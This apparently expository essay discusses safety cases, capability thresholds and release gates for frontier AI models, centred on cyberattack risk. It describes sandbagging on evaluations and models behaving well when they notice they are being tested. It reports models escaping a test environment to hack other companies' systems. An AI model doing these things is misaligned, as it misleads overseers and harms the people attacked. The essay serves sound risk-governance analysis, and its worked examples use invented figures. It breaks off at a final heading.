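# Setting limits on a frontier AI model's dangerous capabilities before release

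## Safety cases, capability thresholds and release gates

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The skills that let such a model repair software can also let it find and exploit zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. This is an example of what researchers call a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause severe harm if somebody used or misused it. Another standard example is helping to make biological weapons.

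Since 2023 several leading developers have published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, specified in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards limit harm from capabilities the model has. They include trained refusals, filters that catch misuse, limits on access and security against theft. People disagree about how far to rely on such thresholds. Some engineers, researchers and policymakers want the developer to set limits before it builds a model and then keep the model within them. Others would decide only after testing the finished model. Still others think that fixed limits on capability are the wrong tool.

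### The stages of a model's life

A gate is a point in development where work or release stops unless stated conditions are met. A developer could set one at any of the stages in the table below, though the stages overlap more in practice than the table shows.

| Stage | What the developer does | What a gate here could require |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the model's size, training data and computing budget | A forecast of dangerous capabilities, and a plan for each, before training starts |
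| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict text and other data, often for weeks or months | Tests on saved copies of the unfinished model, with a pause if they exceed the forecast |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks | New tests, because this training can turn scattered knowledge into working skill |
| Testing | Tries to bring out the most the model can do | Results below the thresholds, or safeguards to match the results |
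| Internal deployment | Uses the model for its own work, before or without public release | Security and monitoring before staff connect the model to company systems |
| Public release | Sells access, or publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download | A reviewed argument that release on these terms is safe enough |
| Later upgrades | Adds tools, better prompting or further training | A fresh assessment once the changes go beyond what the first one covered |

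At the planning gate, the developer has not yet paid for the model and nothing dangerous exists, but there is also no model to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers specify what a conventional machine will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. By release, the evidence is much better, but the developer has paid for the model, may be using it in-house, and has to protect it from theft. If the developer then publishes the parameters (an open-weight release), it cannot take them back.

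### Limiting the model, the user or the work

In arguments about "limits" people often run together things that need different evidence and fail in different ways.

A capability limit restricts what the model can do for any user with its safeguards off. For example, a limit might require that the model be unable to find and exploit zero-days in well-defended software without human help. To meet such a limit, the developer has to build a weaker model, keep the ability from forming, or remove it afterward.

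Limiting access restricts who may use a capability without removing it from the model. For example, a developer might offer a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted security teams. This can work well as long as the vetting is reliable, the customers don't misuse the model, and nobody steals its parameters.

A condition for continuing work bars the developer from starting the next training run, or from releasing the model, until a requirement is met. The requirement may be a capability test, but it could just as well be better security or an outside review unrelated to the model's capabilities.

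In the policies that developers had published by late 2024, a capability threshold mostly worked as a trigger rather than the ceiling the word suggests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a level above which the developer must add safeguards. A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold without breaking its commitments, if it adds the required safeguards.

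### What a safety case contains

Somebody has to judge a developer's claim that a model may pass a gate. For this, several developers and governments have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an imaginary chatbot.

The objective is the standard the system has to meet. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument divides the objective into smaller claims that together would show it is met, such as the claim that the model stays below each threshold on a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence for those claims consists of test results, experts' views on where the thresholds belong, and reports from outside red teams (people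 the developer asks to attack or misuse the system). The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free account can use it, and a second AI system monitors it for misuse. The scope also includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once those improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

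A safety case differs from a collection of test results in two ways. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. The conclusion must also be about outcomes. "We ran the best available tests" may be true and useful as evidence, but the developer still has to explain why the results suggest that serious harm is unlikely.

Nobody can directly measure a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe for a language model, and researchers have not agreed on an acceptable figure. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent over a deployment period as an example. For a one-year period, that is ten thousand times higher than one in ten million, although the paper defines catastrophe somewhat differently. Buhl and colleagues accordingly suggest that early safety cases could use proxies for risk, with capability thresholds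 as their main example. A safety case that uses a threshold then relies on the unstated claim that a model below it is safe enough, and the developer should justify that claim too.

### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

The safety case began in British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a fire broke out in a plutonium production reactor at Windscale, and NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first nuclear installations statute and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, when Parliament consolidated the early statutes into the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Under the Act, nobody may operate a nuclear plant without a licence. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce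 and maintain an adequate safety case.

Nuclear regulation is also the closest industrial model for release gates. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), inspectors look for a satisfactory safety case before each of design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning, and the regulator agrees "hold points" with the company. The first case is mostly a statement of intent. Before construction, the company normally freezes the design and must show by analysis that the plant can run safely. Many operators then commission the plant in two steps, first without radioactive material and then with it. AI developers have no equivalent of the first step, because they can test for a capability only in a model that may already have it.

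*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces in detail how offshore oil reached the same method with more difficulty. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and thirteen people died. The inquiry recommended detailed statutory rules, and Parliament passed an Act in 1971 to allow them, but officials did not finish writing them until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, after some of the largest North Sea fields had started producing.

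On 6 July 1988, after communication between shifts failed, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started equipment before its maintenance was finished. Gas escaped and exploded, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, described the regulator's inspections as "superficial to the point of being of little use".

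Cullen recommended making operators argue that their own platforms were safe. Wilkinson uses two old factory rules to contrast prescriptive regulation with regulation that sets a goal and leaves the method to the company. A 1965 rule forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A 1961 rule required employers to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Cullen thought prescriptive rules encouraged operators to comply without looking for other dangers, and were poorly suited to dangers that arise when components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. The companies also understood their platforms better than any official could, and the technology changed faster than officials could write rules for it.

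From 1992 each offshore operator had to submit a safety case, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had to accept it before operations could begin. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore division, explained that operators would have to submit early enough for discussion "before irrevocable decisions are taken". The system was some way from self-regulation because, as Wilkinson notes, once the regulator accepted a case, the operator committed an offence if it ran the platform in any other way. Fixed rules also remained. Cullen recommended both safety cases and fixed rules, a point Wilkinson makes again in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*.

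Buhl and colleagues see similar conditions in AI. The technology moves quickly, the companies hold most of the expertise, and there are few of them, with enough money to write safety cases. The parallel is fair but limited. Wilkinson counts a competent, independent regulator who can forbid the activity among the common features of every British safety case regime, and a developer that writes a case only for its own managers doesn't face that pressure.

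A safety case can be worse than useless if it is only paperwork. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all fourteen people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes his inquiry's findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The original manufacturers had written the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft at its home base had taken part, and the case was signed off during a slide presentation. About 40 per cent of the risks were still open or badly handled, including the one that killed the crew. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" so that writers would begin with what might go wrong. He still thought the method invaluable when used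 properly. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly agree with him, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

### How the idea reached AI

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to inform decisions on training and release. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability and provided for a pause if the safeguards were not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. According to Buhl and colleagues, four had done so by that October: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Also in 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) started a research programme on safety cases.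 Its researchers later drafted example cases, including a template for arguing that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Most of the AI work deals with deployment: the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming, and argues from those results that it is safe. Aerospace engineers base their case for an aircraft on decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of it. Lee and colleagues' observation that AI developers discover capabilities after training partly answers this criticism. Still, developers choose the training data and the amount of computing, and they could begin the safety case with those choices. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the case during design,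 fill it in through pretraining, and keep updating it after release.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, here applied to cyberattack:

- Inability: the model could not carry out a catastrophic attack in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it.
- Control: it could do so if left unrestricted, but monitoring, isolation or other outside measures would stop it.
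- Trustworthiness: it has the ability and the opportunity, but it behaves as intended reliably enough that it will not do so.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. The dispute over limits before release is mainly about inability arguments, because a developer that promises to keep a model below a certain level of capability is promising that such an argument will succeed.

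To make such an argument, a red team first lists the ways in which a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe and measurable, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real ones. The model must fail these tasks even after the testers have trained it specifically to succeed at them. The testers must also show that this training brings out what the model can do, and that it will keep failing despite any changes after release. Finally, the argument assumes that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out this last assumption as hard to justify, because outsiders will keep finding better software to wrap around a model and no red team will think of all of it. They suggest either arguing that the gains from such software will be small, or watching for them and testing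 again.

Developers nonetheless have the most established methods for inability arguments, and Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on them, though not indefinitely. If capabilities keep growing, models will cross the thresholds, and developers will then have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model behaves safely, using methods that nobody had tried under real conditions as of 2024.

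## The case for setting limits before a model is built

Advocates of setting limits before training say that if a developer waits until a model is finished to argue that it is safe, a dangerous model may already exist. They want the developer to explain beforehand how the design will keep the model within its limits.

People who favor setting limits before a model is built do not all want the same thing. Safety engineers mostly ask for a defined use and a record of design decisions that others can check. Some computer scientists want something close to proof, and a few campaigners want governments to cap the computing power used to build any model.

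### Safety as a matter of design

Feakins and colleagues use the aircraft safety case as an example. Work on it begins long before any test flight, when engineers identify hazards, or potential sources of harm. They first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. A named "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or spend more on reducing it. The company records each hazard and what it did about it in a hazard log. AI developers can do much of this before a model exists. For example, managers could ask whether a new architecture is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to read, or whether to change the training data so that the model learns less about weapons.

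Feakins and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in thirteen AI safety case documents from developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and research groups, and found little of it. Clymer and colleagues tie their safety case to a "deployment window" and say only that developers could adapt the method to decisions about continued training. Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability argument includes the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, and supports that claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting them. Hilton and colleagues discuss development but propose a separate case for pretraining, which separates pretraining from the later decisions that depend on it.

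AI researchers justify borrowing the safety case by pointing to its record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers can no longer appeal to that record if they leave out the methods those industries rely on. This charge of inconsistency is sound, although the record itself is thinly documented.

It is less clear that the through-life approach leads to a limit on capability. In their example of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Feakins and colleagues accept that a developer cannot completely design out the dangerous knowledge, because the training data is too large. They add refusal training, then a further layer of safety training, and let the risk owner accept the remaining risk. A developer could follow every step and still release a model with a dangerous capability behind safeguards.

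Feakins and colleagues' test for accepting a risk is also hard to apply to catastrophes. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the paper notes that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite. Feakins and colleagues use the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it gained. But if the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so somebody still has to set a finite tolerance.

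### Defined uses and operating limits

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has tried to adapt the older methods to AI. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. At OpenAI she worked on a hazard analysis for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. The resulting paper, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), starts from tests of what such a model can do, then looks for harms that could follow when customers use it. The analysis was done before Codex was released but after it had been built.

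A year later, Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) found that the framework's list of hazard sources was too general to help an analyst identify particular hazards. Khlaaf proposed borrowing from self-driving cars the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so its maker has to say which conditions the design covers.

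For AI, Khlaaf's description covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which the system receives data and acts, the protected groups it might harm, and the assets at stake. Analysts examine every category, including those that look harmless, and estimate the probability and severity of each hazard they find. A developer that wants to sell one general model for medicine, law and programming would need a separate assessment for each use. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

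Operating limits do not settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. On this view, the public decides through its institutions how much risk to tolerate, engineers turn that into a threshold, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it.

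Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of mixing up these steps. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, used a safety case to produce a target that should have come first. They also object that companies promise to prevent "catastrophe" or models acting "autonomously" without defining either word. In older industries, a developer can state a requirement as a safety integrity level, which is a permitted rate of failure. At the strictest of the four levels, a protective function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

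Khlaaf has held this position since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, on 7 April. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, and Khlaaf objected on X that the company had not given the false-positive rate. In November, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she told WIRED that people should separate real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed again to the established field of risk assessment. Her position only partly supports a ceiling on capability, because she distrusts general capability tests and much of what companies infer from them. She would require a stated use and a stated level of acceptable risk in advance.

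### Red lines and the burden of proof

In *Make AI safe or make safe AI?* (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts building a system and then trying to make it safe with building only systems that are safe by design. He proposes red lines, which are things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Developers would have to show with high confidence that their systems won't cross these lines. Russell expects this requirement to push developers to understand their systems far better than they do now.

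A red line of this kind limits a model's behaviour, so a model that could break into a bank but reliably never did would satisfy it. The developer could therefore rely on what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, and would not have to show that the model was incapable of breaking in.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell, went further and proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They argued that such agents are hard to test. Giving an agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, but if testers don't, the agent may notice and behave well, so they learn little.

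In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, David Janků argues that a model with dangerous capabilities is a risk even if its developer discovers them in testing and decides not to release it. Somebody could still steal the model from the developer's servers or release it by mistake. He cites as a precedent LLaMA, a Meta model that spread more widely than the company intended. He wants governments to say which systems are too risky to develop, and to require guarantees before development begins.

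A check at release cannot stop an attack that starts during testing, and events in 2026 strengthened this argument for earlier limits. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts that in July OpenAI admitted it had lost control of models in a supposedly secure test environment, and that the models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, from there. In September, Google announced that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

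Calls for earlier action followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that developers must improve capabilities more slowly, and Millar notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that OpenAI's former safety lead wanted model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In November the investor Geoff Ralston, in *Stop!* (2026), asked developers to stop work on AI that improves itself until they had clear evidence of safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazards modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level.

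Only Ralston names something that developers must not build yet. A slower pace gives everybody more time but sets no stopping point, and a hazard scale with safeguards at each level lets a developer keep moving to higher levels as long as it adds the safeguards.

The most exact version of the pre-build position is "guaranteed safe AI", from Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

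- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it.
- A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For cyberattack, the world model would need to describe the computers and networks that the AI system could reach. The specification might forbid any action that gives the system access without the owner's permission, and the guarantee could be an upper bound on the probability of such an action. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, which is a serious weakness against zero-day attacks. If the world model leaves out an unknown flaw in a router, the proof can be valid and the attack can still happen.

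Khlaaf doubted the methods for a different reason. In 2023 she wrote that the usual techniques for building confidence in software, including formal verification, did not carry over to trained models, and that equivalents did not exist or were still in development. So two groups that both want safety settled early disagree about whether anyone can prove a model is safe.

### A cap on computing power

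One way around the difficulty is to limit something regulators can count. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposes this in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). He would start with a hard cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation behind any model's output, and a cap of 10²⁰ operations per second on the speed at which it runs. When he wrote, no system had used as many as 10²⁷ operations in training. Developers would have to report their totals once they reached 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁸ per second. A cluster running at 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about four months to reach 10²⁵ operations.

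Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through hardware. A chip could carry out a set amount of computation and then stop until it received a new licence. It could also connect only to chips in an approved group, which would limit the size of a cluster. His main target is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and he says that at least the United States and China would have to agree. He writes that "developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is a dangerous road," so he would also require licences for the most capable systems below superintelligence, with quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development.

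A cap on computation is the easiest of these proposals to write down, but the least precise about harm. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. He concedes that unless the cap is quite low, it would probably still allow systems capable of serious damage. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for frontier models, after three years a developer could do with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations what had once taken the full 10²⁷. A computing cap could therefore at most back up a limit on cyberattack capability itself.

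### A limit on cyberattack, from plan to release

Suppose a company plans a general model for office work and programming, and decides at the outset that the model must not be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own. The figures below are invented to show what a specification could look like.

Nobody could test the promise as it stands. A usable version might be that the model must not take control of any fully updated practice network. Testers would remove the model's safeguards, retrain it for the task, and allow it $10,000 of computing per attempt. "On its own" means that no human helps after the first instruction. The networks contain unpublished flaws, so the model can't rely on remembering the answer. A success counts only when a person has confirmed it, which addresses Khlaaf's false positives.

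The company also states that the model is intended for its customers' staff to write and repair their own code. Testing the security of other people's systems is outside that use.

The company next makes its design choices, starting with those meant to eliminate the hazard. It leaves detailed accounts of attacks out of the training data and never rewards the model for breaking into anything during reinforcement learning. It sets a computing budget below that of any model known to have crossed the limit. Each choice has a drawback. For example, a model that knows less about attacks may also be worse at finding bugs in customers' software, and the hazard log should record that the company knew this and accepted it. In case elimination fails, the company isolates its test machines and protects the model's parameters against theft from the first day of training. An executive outside the product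 team is accountable for the residual risk.

| Before the company may begin | Evidence due | Result that stops the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A forecast, with a range of error, from smaller models trained in the same way; a check of the training data; the hazard log | The top of the forecast range reaches the limit |
| Each further block of pretraining | Tests on a saved copy, after brief retraining for attack tasks | The copy beats the forecast range, even if it is still under the limit |
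| Each round of reinforcement learning | A list of the tasks to reward, and new tests on the current copy | The copy completes half the steps of any practice attack |
| Use by its own staff | Full tests by an outside team with safeguards off | One confirmed success |
| Public release, or a major upgrade | The whole safety case, with a margin for a year of better tools | One confirmed success, or reviewers reject the argument |

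The rule in the second row is the most unusual because it stops the work when the developer has misjudged its model's skill, before the model has done anything forbidden. After such a mistake, the developer has little reason to trust its forecast for the next month of training.

After a confirmed success, the company halts training, isolates every copy and bars its own staff from using the model. It may return to an earlier copy and change the design, but it may not raise the limit for this model or add filters and carry on. Unlike most thresholds in the developers' own policies, this one sets a level of capability that the model must not exceed.

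The earlier rows matter even if the final tests are good, because testing alone can't establish that a model's success rate is extremely low. Suppose the model fails all of 300 attempts. If those attempts are independent and typical of real attacks, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below 1 per cent, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the figure for the strictest safety integrity level, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Real attackers also choose their targets, so the test attempts would not be typical of real attacks. The rest of the confidence has to come from reasons, found in the design and training record, to think that the model never acquired the skill.

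### Aircraft have a known use

One objection is that the comparison with aircraft fails from the start. An aircraft's designers know what it is for and can calculate the strength of a wing from its drawings. A general model has no single use, and its developers do not design its abilities one by one. Khlaaf concedes the second point, writing that the design of a machine learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". In the example above, the evidence due before pretraining is a forecast, whereas an aircraft designer would have a calculation.

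Supporters of setting limits first reply that if a developer can't state a system's limits, that counts against building it. Khlaaf says that without defined operating limits, a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Trail of Bits, her employer at the time, told an American government agency in *ToB NTIA Comments* that without legal standards, accountability can work only by assessing "already specified claims". An auditor can't hold a developer to claims it hasn't specified. Russell argues that if a developer says it can't demonstrate safety because it doesn't understand its model, that is a reason not to build the model.

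I think this is right about who should carry the burden, but it doesn't make the burden easier to meet. If nobody can meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban on general models above some level of ability. Aguirre would accept that for the most powerful systems. Feakins and colleagues ask for much less, because they allow a risk owner to accept residual risk.

Defining a model's approved uses also protects less against cyberattack than against most hazards. The maker of a self-driving car can have it refuse to drive in snow, but somebody who steals a model's parameters will ignore its approved uses. For this danger, limits on use therefore can't replace limits on what the model can do.

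The worked example requires less of the developer than Russell does. The developer doesn't need to know everything the model will learn, but it must state what it expects, check often, and stop when a forecast is wrong. This works only if the forecasts are accurate enough that an unexpected result is informative, and the tests detect the skill while the model is still a half-trained copy on an isolated machine.

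## The case for testing the finished model against thresholds

Most developers' published frameworks put the decisive check after the model is built. The developer tests the model against thresholds described in advance, and may release it if it falls below them or if its safeguards are strong enough.

The frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the companies. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described three of them in early 2025 in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. OpenAI's framework required the company to reduce risks to a certain level before it released a model or developed it further. Anthropic said in its framework that it intended to keep risks acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework listed worrying capabilities and levels of security, but the company had not yet committed to any safeguards.

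### Reasons to wait for the results

Supporters of this approach want to base decisions on evidence. Before training, a company can only forecast what its model will do, and people can dispute that forecast indefinitely. Once the model is trained, testers can give it a hacking task and see whether it succeeds.

Testing is also better for finding dangers nobody expected. A design plan covers the dangers its writers thought of, but a general model may have others. A company that tests the finished model can look for abilities nobody planned and match its safeguards to what it finds.

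Rules that apply before training can also stop models that would have been harmless. Suppose companies plan ten large models, two of which would be dangerous, and nobody can tell beforehand which two. A ban on models of that size would stop the eight useful models along with the two dangerous ones. If the companies instead built all ten, and their tests caught a dangerous model nine times in ten, they would keep the eight useful models and release 0.2 dangerous ones on average.

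Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how often the tests actually fail. It also depends on what happens before the tests, since someone could steal a dangerous model during training.

### The cyber inability template

Developers have mostly not stated the reasoning that leads from a test score to a release decision. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out that reasoning for cyberattack. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the UK's AI Safety Institute. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood kind.

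The template starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test result or a document can support each of them directly. Developers get from one claim to the next in two main ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and the developer must also defend the assumption that no part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can check with one about something similar that testers can measure, and the developer must defend the assumption that the two are similar enough. On the diagram, Goemans and colleagues mark "defeaters" beside the claims. These are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

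The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Unlike the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, this claim has no number. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably, and that a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. They also leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the model's benefits too.

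The developer then splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody knows yet. Testers can list and test for the conventional attacks. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state that may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The methods include exploiting software flaws, writing malware and sending deceptive messages tailored to the victim. There are far too many combinations to test, so the developer starts with the easiest attacks. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with the harder ones.

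### One risk model, from claim to evidence

Goemans and colleagues work through one risk model in detail. The attacker is a "technical non-expert" trying to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water systems. An example is a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", such as somebody with one to three years of professional experience.

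Nobody can safely test that on a real power station, so the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. A computer can mark these because the player either finds the text or doesn't. One set of challenges covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To learn what a score means, the developer ideally recruits non-experts and apprentices and records how they do with only web search to help them. In the example below, it sets the threshold somewhat under the apprentices' score.

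The developer tests the model in several settings because people could use it in different ways. Some would simply chat with it, so testers give it to non-experts and measure how much better they do with it. Someone with a little technical skill could also build an agent, a version of the model that works through a task with its own tools, and the agent might do better than its builder. Testers therefore also run the model by itself and with a person who gives it occasional hints.

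The scores in this table are invented.

| | Finding flaws (out of 40) | Exploiting flaws (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web search only (average) | 4 | 2 |
| Apprentices with web search only (average) | 14 | 12 |
| **Threshold** | **10** | **8** |
| Non-experts using the model (average) | 7 | 4 |
| Model alone, with tools | 6 | 5 |
| Model with tools, extra training and hints | 9 | 7 |

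Every score with the model is below the threshold, so the developer can say that the model passes. The developer still has to show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. How hard they must try depends on the attacker. For a data analyst with $1,000, ordinary prompts and tools may be enough. For a state, the testers would need to use the best known methods, including further training, and continue until more effort brought little improvement. The developer must also rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

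Even then, the result is limited, because Goemans and colleagues count help as uplift only if it raises the attacker to a higher tier. In the example, non-experts solve 7 challenges with the model instead of 4, which doesn't count. A small improvement spread over thousands of attackers could still do a lot of damage, and Goemans and colleagues name larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further work.

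Forty challenges are also too few. If they were a random sample of the tasks that matter, nine successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 12 to 38 per cent, a range that includes the apprentices' score of 35 per cent. With 400 challenges and the same rate of success, the range would narrow to about 19 to 27 per cent, clearly below the apprentices' score.

### What could defeat the argument

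| Step | What could defeat it | What Goemans and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for novel attacks | Harm happens faster than the developer can respond; the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw the model | They leave this to a fuller safety case |
| Choosing risk models | Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
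| Choosing tasks | The developer picks tasks the model does badly; separate scores miss skills that are dangerous in combination | Have outsiders check the choice of tasks |
| Bringing out the model's full ability | Other people find better tools and keep them private; a state has better training data | Set thresholds low enough to leave a margin |
| Ruling out sandbagging | Extra training fails to bring out a hidden skill | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between related models |

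Better tests would help with some of these problems, but two of them come from the developer's own interests. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks on which the model will fail, and later a reason not to withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and recommend independent review at several steps, but their template doesn't give reviewers the power to stop a release.

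### What is left now that models pass the tests

When Goemans and colleagues published the template in November 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments, which were plausible because models were still weak. The leading models are now too capable for such arguments. The template's hardest flaw-finding challenges involve complex new flaws that existing tools would miss. A developer with a model like Mythos Preview, which has found thousands of zero-days, can't credibly claim that the model would fail to raise a data analyst to apprentice level.

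The template also covers only attacks by people using a model, and only at the point when the developer is deciding whether to deploy it. Goemans and colleagues called attacks by AI systems acting on their own "speculative". But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, no human attacker was using them, and the company was still testing them. A developer could have filled in the whole template without considering such an attack.

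The template still works as intended for weaker models. Many new models are smaller or cheaper than the leading ones, and a developer can use a short inability case to show that such a model needs no special safeguards against cyberattack.

For a stronger model, the developer could move up the tiers and argue, for example, that the model can't raise an expert to the level of a state. But starting with the easiest attacks no longer saves work. If a model fails at those, testers can infer that it would fail at harder ones, but if it succeeds, they have to test harder ones to find its limit. The comparison groups are also harder to recruit. A developer can pay a few dozen data analysts to spend a week on challenges, but it can't easily hire a team that matches a state's hackers, who may spend years and many millions of dollars on one operation.

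The more practical option is to keep the risk models and change the claim. The developer admits that the model could raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, but argues that the safeguards would stop a non-expert from getting that help. Testers then set the same challenges with the safeguards on, and try to bypass those safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. It doesn't cover a stolen copy or an open-weight release, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

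Test-then-decide is also better at showing that a model needs safeguards than at showing that it doesn't, because results above a threshold are easier to trust than results below it. A model that solves a challenge it has never seen has the skill, but a model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools.

### Novel attacks

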